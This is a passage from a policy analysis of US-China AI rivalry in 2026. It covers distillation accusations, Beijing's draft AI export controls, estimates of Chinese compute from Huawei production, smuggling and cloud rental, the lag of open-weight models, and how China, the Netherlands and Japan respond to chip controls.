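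The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that developers who rely on distillation may come to depend on others' breakthroughs. A student model trained mainly on a teacher model's answers can come close to the teacher on particular tasks but will struggle to surpass it.

Chinese companies have used distillation openly. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. In February 2026, researchers from the Shanghai university and the food-delivery company Meituan reported using GPT-4o, by then almost two years old, to write plans for teams of AI agents, and then training a smaller model to do the planning. These papers show that distillation is routine in China, but we can learn little from them about whether companies are secretly copying the newest American models.

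### The accusation against six companies

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory about the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the agencies accuse the six companies of having drawn billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development strategy, as quoted in SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They also think it likely that the Chinese government knew.

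The companies allegedly spread their requests across developers, cloud platforms and resellers to avoid notice. If a company divided 10 billion fragments among 10,000 accounts over 100 days, each account would collect 10,000 a day, which a programmer with a coding agent can easily exceed. The agencies advise American developers to look for unusual patterns and share what they find with one another. MeriTalk adds a recommendation that developers subtly alter their answers when they suspect distillation, to make them less useful as training data. If the suspicion is wrong, an honest customer gets a worse answer without knowing it.

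Distillation is not illegal in itself, and developers around the world use it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict its use for building competing models, but a violation is a breach of contract, which is hard to enforce against a company in Hangzhou. When the White House made a similar accusation in April, the Chinese embassy called it "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*. In July, American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu and warned that some of the activity could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against actual theft, but made no concrete commitment.

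A US official who knew about those talks told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Both accounts are convenient for the people who give them. If distillation explains China's progress, American officials need not conclude that the chip controls failed or that Chinese engineers are very good. The volume of text suggests that the truth is somewhere in between. Ten billion fragments would be a two-thousandth of the 20 trillion in the hypothetical training run, so distillation can't account for most of what a model learns. But a small number of good examples can matter greatly in the last rounds of training, when models learn to reason and write working code.

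Better blocking by American companies would test how much Chinese models depend on distillation. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, expects abilities built on distillation to prove fragile as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If Chinese models then fall further behind, the US official was right, but if the gap stays the same, distillation was probably never the main reason they kept up.

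*US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers also build products on Chinese open-weight models. They don't need to hide this, because the Chinese developers chose to publish the weights.

### China's own list

Beijing is now preparing to control some of its AI exports too. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of those that companies may not export or may export only with permission. The AI technologies include models, agents and computing clusters. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the ministries want to prohibit some exports outright, including the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of agents that serve national defence.

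The draft would cover the deployment abroad of any model that contains a restricted technology, but not foreigners' use of a Chinese model through a website, an app or a programming interface. It would also exempt technology that is already public through an open-source release or an academic paper. It would simplify licensing for open-source exports and for Chinese companies that run their own computing centres overseas. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), exporters had to start registering certain transfers on the day the ministries published the draft, and the public had until 15 November to comment.

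This is nearly the reverse of Lutnick's June order. He restricted the use of two models whose weights never left Anthropic's control, while China would restrict the technology itself but not its use. Beijing had considered something closer to the American approach. Reuters reported in July that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

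China's commerce ministry says it wants such controls to prevent misuse, though they seem odd for a country whose companies give their model weights away. The ministry mentions systems that can write and modify malicious software without human help. Epoch AI's Firefox experiment with GLM-5.3 suggests that this worry is reasonable, since people who want to attack Chinese companies can download that model too.

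Commercial interests may have changed too. Free weights were a good way to win users abroad when Chinese models were little known. As the models improve, their developers have more to gain from selling access, which the draft would not restrict. Chinese analysts quoted by Global Times say the country used to depend on imported technology and now exports its own, so it has more to protect. American policy may push in the same direction. The Trivium China Podcast observed in July that Washington was moving to limit the spread of Chinese open models in the United States at the same time as Beijing was moving to limit their spread abroad.

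Some Chinese companies have reportedly warned regulators that tighter controls would slow innovation and lose them users in other countries, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*. The exemptions look like a response to these warnings, but exempting weights that are already public doesn't settle how the rules would apply to unreleased models. If officials count the first release of a model that contains a listed technology as an export, the developer will need their permission to publish it, and Beijing will be able to stop an open-weight model before anyone abroad can download it.

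## What the controls have done to Chinese computing power and models

In December 2026 the strongest open-weight model is Chinese, and by one measure it is only three months behind the best American model. One of the largest AI data centres in China has about 7% of the computing power of the largest in the United States. Opponents of export controls can cite the three-month gap as proof that the controls have failed, while supporters can cite the gap in computing power as proof that they have worked. Export controls act directly on a country's stock of chips and affect its models only through those chips, so the two gaps need to be measured separately.

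Researchers usually compare stocks of chips in H100-equivalents, calculated by dividing a chip's arithmetic speed by that of Nvidia's H100. Huawei's Ascend 910C counts as about 0.76 and Nvidia's B200 as about 2.5. The measure ignores software, so it probably overstates the usefulness of Huawei's chips, whose programming tools are years behind Nvidia's.

### China's largest data centres

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate the computing power of Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia. AI servers give off so much heat that the coolers on a building's roof indicate roughly how much power it can use. Epoch AI's researchers counted the coolers and found four buildings with enough of them for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Coloured blurs on some of the fans showed that they were turning. From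 the dates when the buildings opened and Huawei's sales about four months earlier, the researchers estimated that the three working buildings hold about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power as Huawei's Horinger campus. Even at the top of the estimated range, Horinger would have only an eighth of Colossus 2's computing power. According to Epoch AI, the world's largest site already had 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, which puts Horinger a little over two years behind. Epoch AI searched China's main data-centre regions and found just two sites that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the campus will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, after two more buildings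 open.

A country can also spread its chips over many smaller sites, so the national totals matter more. Figures in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) imply that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of roughly 22 million worldwide. Large American cloud companies own about 16 million, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a blog post that draws on Epoch AI's data. That is about eight times the Chinese total, close to the nine-to-one ratio that Parrack uses in his argument for a slowdown.

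### Four sources of compute

Chinese companies can buy advanced chips legally, buy Chinese ones, buy smuggled ones, or rent computing power abroad.

| Source | H100-equivalents | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally | 220,000 | H20s, up to the ban of April 2025 |
| Bought legally | about 40,000 | H200s, December 2025 to November 2026 |
| Made in China | 880,000 | Huawei's production in 2026 |
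| Smuggled | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) | All years to the end of 2025 |
| Rented abroad | about 1 million (670,000 to 9 million) | Chips in use in 2026 |

The estimates cover different periods and leave out some chips, such as the H800s that China bought before October 2023, so the rows do not add up to a total.

Legal purchases are now the smallest source of China's computing power. China spent nearly $18 billion on H20s, but the chip computes so slowly that together they equal only 220,000 H100s. The January 2026 rule on H200s could have let in far more computing power. Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that it would allow exports of up to one million chips. Grunewald thinks that only about 40,000 had arrived by November because Beijing restricted the purchases (*What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*,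 2026). On these estimates, the rule permitted about 25 times the number that had arrived.

### Huawei's memory shortage

Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips, which are on average almost seven times as powerful as Huawei's. Nvidia will therefore produce about 25 times as much computing power, equivalent to 23 million H100s compared with Huawei's 880,000 (Somala and Bye, 2026, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*).

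The full report behind that comparison breaks Huawei's 2026 production down by the memory in each chip. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make:

- 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, which use slower memory that Chinese factories can supply
- 430,000 Ascend 910Cs, which use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from South Korea that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled
- 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with Chinese HBM
- 80,000 Ascend 950DTs with smuggled HBM.

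About a third of the chips depend on foreign memory. Chinese companies collected more than 10 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory before the United States restricted it in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. American officials took more than two years to add memory to the October 2022 chip controls, and the delay has kept Huawei supplied for about two more years.

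The shortage has also changed Huawei's designs. The 950PR has as much memory as the 910C but reads it at half the speed. Huawei sells it for the first stage of answering a question, when the model processes the user's text, which takes a lot of arithmetic but less memory traffic. Huawei has made its logic dies about 40% smaller, too. TSMC made many of the dies in the 910C, while the new chips depend much more on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. SMIC's older process leaves more defects, and a large die is more likely to contain one. The Ascend 950 ends up with about half the arithmetic speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

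Memory limits Huawei's chip production more than logic dies do, however. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chip supply chains, calculated that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. Chinese memory makers are further behind. If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), it could make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output that year.

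Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because demand in China exceeds supply, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). Lutnick and Huang warned that controls would help Huawei compete in markets outside China, but so far the shortage has delayed that competition.

### How many chips are smuggled

Epoch AI estimated in two ways how much computing power has been smuggled into China. It first added up the chips that had left the legal supply chain according to indictments and journalists, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered that figure to account for allegations that might be false and chips that might never have reached China, then raised it to account for undetected cases. The second method multiplied the likely number of dealers in China by the amount each one sells. The two methods gave middle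 estimates of 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, and combining them gave 660,000, about a third of all the computing power in China.

The result depends most on the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI assumes that this share is probably about 25% but could be as low as 10% or as high as 80%. If 200,000 of the alleged chips reached China, a detection rate of 80% would imply a total of 250,000, while 10% would imply 2 million. Researchers based the 25% figure partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not closely resemble chip smuggling.

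Other estimates are similar. CNAS (2025) put the number at about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, and ChinaTalk later calculated 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025. Trade statistics provide a separate check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

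The highest estimate is from SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), which says that restricted Nvidia chips with a combined power use of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, counting its share of the server, and a B200 about 2. So 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.1 million H100s, or 750,000 B200s, which are equal to about 1.9 million H100s. The figure therefore implies between one and two million H100-equivalents. The estimate includes 2026, when smuggling may have grown, so it could be consistent with Epoch AI's lower one.

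Much of SemiAnalysis's evidence is available only to paying subscribers, but the firm has published some trade data. China records importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan records exporting to China. Some mismatch is normal because China counts goods by where they were made and Taiwan by where it ships them. The same customs category also includes ordinary servers that need no licence. The prices are stronger evidence. Servers entering China from Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each in 2026, and Nanos and colleagues argue that only AI servers cost so much. They find at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026. At the prices in a recent American prosecution, that would buy about 620,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as many as Epoch AI estimates for all previous years combined.

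Epoch AI's middle estimate is that chips smuggled into China make up 3% of the world's AI chips but a third of China's, because China has so few. The global share is consistent with Nvidia's description of smuggling as "a drop in the bucket", which Tom's Hardware reported in October in *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*.

### Megaspeed

Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the chips in Epoch AI's list of allegations. In one, the Justice Department accused employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. The other concerns Megaspeed, the Singapore company that Trump's Cabinet disagreed about in November.

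Grunewald writes that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. Mainland China has received less than a third as many under the H200 licences. Megaspeed put many of its chips in data centres in Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal. Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as security. New York Times reporters who visited Megaspeed's Singapore office in 2025 found two employees. C4ADS (2026), a group that investigates illicit trade, thinks Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China.

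Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request. It found about 86,000 of the chips but could not find the other 50,000. Nvidia said it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them told reporters that they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said that it had located "substantially" all the chips after visiting more warehouses, and Huang said Nvidia had "counted every one". Megaspeed denies smuggling any. If Nvidia is right, Epoch AI's total for known allegations should fall by more than a third.

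Prosecutors have since taken a different view. On 8 December 2026, the Justice Department charged the head of a Chinese electronics company affiliated with Megaspeed with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China (*CEO linked to Megaspeed charged with conspiring to divert Nvidia chips*, 2026). The department says some of the servers were for Megaspeed and its customers, including customers with ties to the Chinese military. No court has yet tested the charges. Because they connect the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, which Epoch AI had counted separately, its list may include some chips twice.

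Whatever the courts decide, the US government knew little about where the chips went. It relied on the seller to check one of the seller's largest customers in the region, and a year later the two sides still publicly disagree about where 50,000 chips are, enough to train a leading model. Huang, who for years had insisted there was no evidence of smuggling, told the Senate five days before the charges that he now believed it was happening.

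Nvidia chips have also reached universities on a US blacklist, buyers that American officials specifically meant to exclude, according to *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026). Grunewald reports that Chinese financing documents suggest Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers in China, though Moonshot disputes the documents. If they are accurate, the company that developed the strongest open-weight model has been getting around the controls.

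### Chips that never enter China

Nobody knows how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad, because cloud companies don't publish the figure. The blog post on American cloud companies puts it between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure assumes that Chinese customers could be using most of the computing power that American developers don't use, so it is more an upper limit than an estimate. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which relays a report from the South China Morning Post, gives 1 million for 2026 and a forecast of 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

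Grunewald concludes that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of the computing power available to China. If so, the controls have been only about half as restrictive as they look on paper. American officials had deliberately allowed the rentals. The November rule on remote access is meant to stop them, and Nanos and colleagues report that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips while banks hold back loans. The October forecast of 2.8 million is probably too high now.

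### How far behind the models are

Several researchers have measured how long the best open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so this delay is a reasonable guide to China's lag. It is an indirect measure, because some open-weight models are American and some Chinese models are closed.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on the Progress Index, a combined score from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

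When Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, the lag was only 64 days, but it grows daily until a better open-weight model appears. If one appeared every four months, each starting 64 days behind, the lag would range from about two to six months and average four. Figures from the day of a release therefore understate the usual lag. Epoch AI finds the same four-month average on its Capabilities Index since January 2026, with a difference of 8 points. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead compares the length of the tasks that models can complete and finds a lag of 4.4 months.

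The type of test makes a larger difference. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Developers can practise for a public test, or its questions can end up in the training data. The secret tests probably show better how a model will handle unfamiliar work, and the lag they find overlaps with the six to nine months that Sacks gave for the American lead. The lag on the secret tests was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model, and has grown since.

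All these comparisons use released models. American developers have stronger unreleased models, and Chinese developers may too, so the actual gap between them could be larger or smaller than these comparisons show.

### Turning a compute deficit into months

An eightfold deficit in chips might be expected to put China further behind than this. Suppose that leading training runs grow 4.5 times a year and that a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute. If a model's ability depended on compute alone, the follower would match today's leading model once its own training runs had grown tenfold:

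Lag in months = 12 × log(deficit) ÷ log(yearly growth) = 12 × log 10 ÷ log 4.5 ≈ 18

The largest data centres have recently grown more slowly than that. Epoch AI finds that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which means it grows by a factor of 3.3 each year. If training runs now grow at the same rate, a tenfold deficit amounts to a lag of 23 months. Slower growth makes the lag longer because the follower needs more time to catch up.

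These calculated lags are at least twice as long as the lag on any of the tests. The formula leaves out the better methods that developers keep finding to train an equally good model with less computation. Many of these methods spread quickly through papers, open-weight models and engineers who change jobs. Suppose that better methods cut the computation needed to a third each year, and that both countries get them at once. The follower's useful compute then grows 3.3 × 3, or about 10 times a year, and a tenfold deficit amounts to a lag of 12 months.

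| Compute deficit | 4.5× yearly growth, fixed methods | 3.3× yearly growth, fixed methods | 3.3× yearly growth, shared better methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 13 months | 16 months | 8 months |
| 10 times | 18 months | 23 months | 12 months |
| 14 times | 21 months | 27 months | 14 months |

The deficit may also be smaller than eight to one. Counting a million rented chips as China's instead of the American companies' changes the totals from 2 million and 16 million to 3 million and 15 million, a ratio of five to one. With shared methods, that ratio gives a lag of about eight months, in line with the secret tests. The agreement is partly luck, because the rate of improvement in methods is an assumption, but the calculation shows that a large compute gap can exist alongside a small model gap.

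Distillation could explain some of the remaining difference on public tests, because it lets a follower train a model with less compute. Chinese companies may also devote a larger share of their compute to training, since American companies have more customers and need chips to serve them.

The compute gap also has effects that model scores do not measure. With eight times the compute, the United States can run about eight times as many copies of an equally good model, the advantage Parrack relies on. If AI does more of the work of improving AI, that advantage could eventually widen the gap between the two countries' models too.

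### China without the controls

The effect of the controls is the difference between what China has and what it would have had without them, which nobody can observe directly. Without controls, Chinese companies would have bought many more Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could not have made enough for everyone, so American companies would have had fewer. China would also have smuggled and rented fewer chips. Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before the October 2022 controls. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* notes that Chinese chip production had been developing for years before the AI boom, and the United States had already put Huawei on its Entity List in 2019.

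At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $50 billion a year that Huang gave for the Chinese market would buy about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, more than three times Huawei's production in 2026. One year of such purchases would have raised China's stock from about 2 million to almost 5 million and cut the American advantage from eightfold to little more than threefold. On the table's last set of assumptions, that change is worth between four and five months, while with fixed methods it would be worth about nine.

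That is a rough estimate of C, the months of delay that export controls impose on a rival, in the earlier formula for the new lead, L − D + C. It is probably too high, because China would have bought some of the chips it now smuggles as part of that $50 billion. But even four months would be about half of the lead that Sacks claims, and far more than the three to six days of delay that Astral Codex Ten estimated for basic safety rules.

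Supporters of the controls can also point to the choices of Chinese developers, who still use Nvidia chips when they can get them. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with Huawei's engineers on hand, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI expects this preference to last for at least a few more years because the software for Chinese chips has many bugs and poor documentation. Older Nvidia chips would also have been valuable to China. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful chip clusters with public records mainly used chips of the H100's generation, according to the Institute for Progress. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million H200s would have given China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

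The strongest case for the controls concerns those on chipmaking machines and memory. Without them, Huawei could have kept using TSMC's factories and South Korean high-bandwidth memory, as it managed to do for the 910C. Its 2026 chips have smaller dies and slower memory because it lost reliable access to those factories and that memory. A lack of customers cannot explain these weaknesses. Neither can poor design, since Huawei's engineers have built systems that link more chips than Nvidia's.

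A longer-term argument against the controls is that they gave Chinese chipmakers customers they could not have won from Nvidia in open competition. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese makers delivered 1.65 million AI chips as Nvidia's share of the Chinese market, which it once had almost to itself, fell below 60%. Meituan, the food-delivery company, says it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines. In August 2025 a Huawei executive said that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American limits on computing power (Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*), but the shortages of 2026 make this hard to believe.

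Much of the quality of Nvidia's software comes from years of work with leading developers, who run demanding work on the chips and report the faults they find. Export controls have led some of China's best AI engineers to do the same for Huawei. Epoch AI describes how this process could reinforce itself, as better software attracts more developers, who find more faults, but considers it barely under way.

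Chinese memory production is also growing fast. CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, was using about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis expects it to use 100,000 a month in 2028. On optimistic assumptions about all Chinese memory makers, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, up from under 1 million now. That would be less than a fifth of Nvidia's likely output in 2028 but more than half of its output in 2026, and the United States could no longer restrict this supply by refusing licences.

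Both arguments can be right, since one is mainly about the 2020s and the other about the 2030s. Someone who expects the decisive advances within a few years, as Amodei does, should value a delay now even if it leads to a stronger Huawei later. Someone who agrees with Ding that AI will take decades to spread through the economy has less reason to accept a Chinese chip industry that no longer needs American technology in exchange for a few months' delay.

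If Beijing would have built up Huawei just as fast without the controls, they cost the United States only the lost sales. If Chinese companies would otherwise have kept buying from Nvidia and left Huawei short of customers, as Huang believes, the controls created a competitor. Huawei's output in 2027, once the stockpile of foreign memory is gone, will be an early test. If output drops, the controls on HBM are still working and Chinese suppliers are not ready. If it keeps rising without large-scale smuggling, China has become self-reliant sooner than Epoch AI expects.

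## How China and third countries respond

Farrell and Newman's (2019) theory of weaponized interdependence, a tactic of economic coercion, would predict China's push to make its own memory chips. Money, goods and information travel through networks, and companies seeking efficiency tend to route most of this traffic through a few hubs. A state with authority over a hub can use it to watch others (the "panopticon effect") or cut them off (the "chokepoint effect"). By 2016, for example, some 11,000 financial institutions sent their payment instructions through one Belgian cooperative, SWIFT, so the United States and Europe could shut a country's banks out of most international payments.

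The tactic requires a state to have legal or physical control of the hub and institutions that can use that control. American agencies could make internet companies hand over foreigners' data, but none could make them cut a country off from the internet. If several states share the hubs, they have to agree. The United States has a strong institution, BIS, for controlling chips, but some of the most important hubs are in the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea.

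The drawback of cutting others off from a hub is that they start to build around it. In 2018 the United States cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from American parts, which appears to have made the Chinese government rethink its reliance on foreign chips. States stay in a network only while they gain more than they lose by it, as Farrell and Newman put it. They thought the greatest risk to the United States was that its allies would leave, because allies also control hubs or could set up their own.

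### China's own hub

Rare earths are 17 metals used in strong magnets, lasers and chip-making equipment. Their ores are fairly common, but separating the metals is difficult and polluting. China refines more than 90% of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

In April 2025, two days after Trump announced steep tariffs, Beijing began requiring export licences for seven of these metals. The next month Ford stopped a Chicago factory for a week because it ran short of magnets. Washington had by then restricted sales of chip-design software to China, but lifted that restriction in early July as magnet shipments recovered. Two weeks later it let Nvidia sell the H20 again, and Lutnick said this was part of the magnet deal. The H20 decision may therefore have owed more to China's leverage than to Lutnick's theory about addicting Chinese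 developers to American technology.

Beijing went much further on 9 October 2025, ten days after BIS had extended its Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. It added five metals to its controls and imitated the American foreign direct product rule. A product made abroad would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of its value. Officials would decide case by case on licences for anything meant for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or finer. Read literally, the rule might have required a Japanese supplier to get Beijing's permission to send equipment to TSMC.

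Three weeks later, Trump and Xi met in South Korea. China suspended the October controls for a year, and the United States suspended its ownership rule and dropped a threatened 100% tariff. China has since extended its suspension by two months, to 10 January 2027 (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). It has also paused until 27 January a ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in chips and weapons. The ban on sales to American military users still applies (Global Times, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026), and so do the licensing requirements from April 2025.

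Using this hub also hurts China, because it pushes other countries to develop their own supplies. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials, an American rare-earth producer, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. Japan's experience suggests that replacing Chinese supply will be slow. After China held back shipments during a dispute over islands in 2010, Japan financed an Australian supplier and redesigned products to use less of the metals. Its dependence on China took more than a decade to fall from about 90% to about 60%.

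### Licensed chips that China will not let in

Beijing has discouraged purchases from Nvidia since the summer of 2025, when the internet regulator summoned the company over alleged security risks in the H20 chip. That autumn officials reportedly barred foreign AI chips from data centres built with state money, and some local governments offered cheaper electricity to data centres that used Chinese chips. The state had already set up a 344 billion yuan ($47 billion) fund for the chip industry in 2024.

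The policy is clearest with the H200, which Washington has licensed for about ten Chinese buyers. In July 2026 the head of BIS told Congress that exports to China had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). By August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 of the 100,000 chips the US allows per company, and Beijing wanted the rest kept outside the mainland (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*, 2026). Chinese customs was still blocking the licensed chips in September, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). That seems right for the great majority of the chips, but not for the first small batches.

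Many of the chips have apparently stopped in Hong Kong. American export law treats the city as part of China, but it lies outside the mainland's customs border, so chips with a US licence can enter without Beijing's approval. Two people told Reuters in November that about 600,000 H200s were waiting there (AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026)).

That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter that ended in October and has since stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At an assumed $25,000 each, that would be 96,000 chips. Either Nvidia has not yet counted most of the stockpile as sold, or the stockpile is much smaller than Reuters' sources think.

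Beijing is rationing the chips. In July officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers for training models, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, but should prefer Chinese chips for running them. This policy makes some sense, because Chinese hardware and software cause developers the most trouble in training. It is also expensive for the companies. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier.

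Chinese companies are looking for other ways to buy from Nvidia. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with US rules, worth over $35 billion at list price. If those cards arrive, the companies will probably use many of them to run models, the work that Beijing wants Chinese chips to do.

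### Can it be rational to refuse scarce chips?

If there really are 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, they have about two-thirds as much computing power as all the chips Huawei will make in 2026. Letting them into mainland China would hardly hurt Huawei this year, since it can already sell everything it makes. Keeping them out makes economic sense only as an investment in later production, because guaranteed customers might encourage Chinese chipmakers to build more factories and improve their software.

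A rough calculation shows how large that effect would have to be. If the computation a dollar buys keeps doubling every two and a half years, 600,000 H100-equivalents today are worth about as much as 1.8 million in 2030. On Epoch AI's optimistic forecast, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million in 2030. Protection would then break even if it raised that year's output by 10–15%, which seems possible. But if a shortage of memory held Huawei to around 1 million a year, protection would have to nearly triple its output. That is very unlikely, because Huawei does not lack customers.

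Refusal is easier to defend if Beijing expects Washington to cut off supplies again, as it did with the H20 in April 2025. It also does less harm while Chinese companies can rent or smuggle chips, though the November rule on remote access may increase that harm. The time scale matters most, because a government that expected AI to settle the balance of power by 2028 would presumably take every chip it could get. Beijing's choice is therefore some evidence for Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that China is not sprinting towards superintelligence. But officials responsible for the chip industry may simply have won an argument with the AI companies, or Beijing may be holding out for better chips.

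### The Netherlands and Japan

When BIS restricted exports of chip-making machines to China in October 2022, American toolmakers lost Chinese customers, while the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron could still take many of the orders. Washington therefore pressed the Netherlands and Japan to adopt similar controls, and both agreed in January 2023. Both worried about China's military and relied on American protection. They also knew that the United States could restrict their companies' sales without their agreement, because the machines depend on American technology. ASML's EUV machines, for instance, use light sources made in San Diego. When BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to more chip-making machines in December 2024, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan because they had their own controls, so the two governments kept control of licensing.

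Japan's rules took effect in July 2023 and cover 23 kinds of equipment without naming China. The Dutch rules followed in September and cover ASML's more advanced deep-ultraviolet machines, the generation before the EUV machines that the Dutch government had never let ASML ship to China. ASML expected the restrictions to cost it 10–15% of its Chinese sales, but China's share of its revenue rose from 14% in 2022 to 36% in 2024 as Chinese factories rushed to buy the less advanced machines that the rules still allowed. Both governments accepted controls on the best equipment, while their companies kept selling the rest and servicing most of what they had already sold.

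China has put pressure on countries that cooperate with Washington in other ways. Three days after the Dutch published their rules, it announced that exports of gallium and germanium would require licences. In September 2025 the Dutch government, under American pressure, took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in Nijmegen that makes simple chips for cars. Beijing then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and carmakers warned that they might have to stop production. The Dutch government suspended its order in November.

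The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would demand much more of the Dutch by barring ASML from selling or servicing chip machines in China. This would put up to $9 billion of sales at risk (IO+, *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act*, 2026), nearly a quarter of ASML's 2025 revenue. Dutch ministers had already gone to Washington twice by June to object (NL Times, *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*, 2026). On 26 November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the bill goes "far, far too far" and that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). Members of parliament supported ASML (The Hague Insider, *Netherlands draws red line over US MATCH Act*, 2026).

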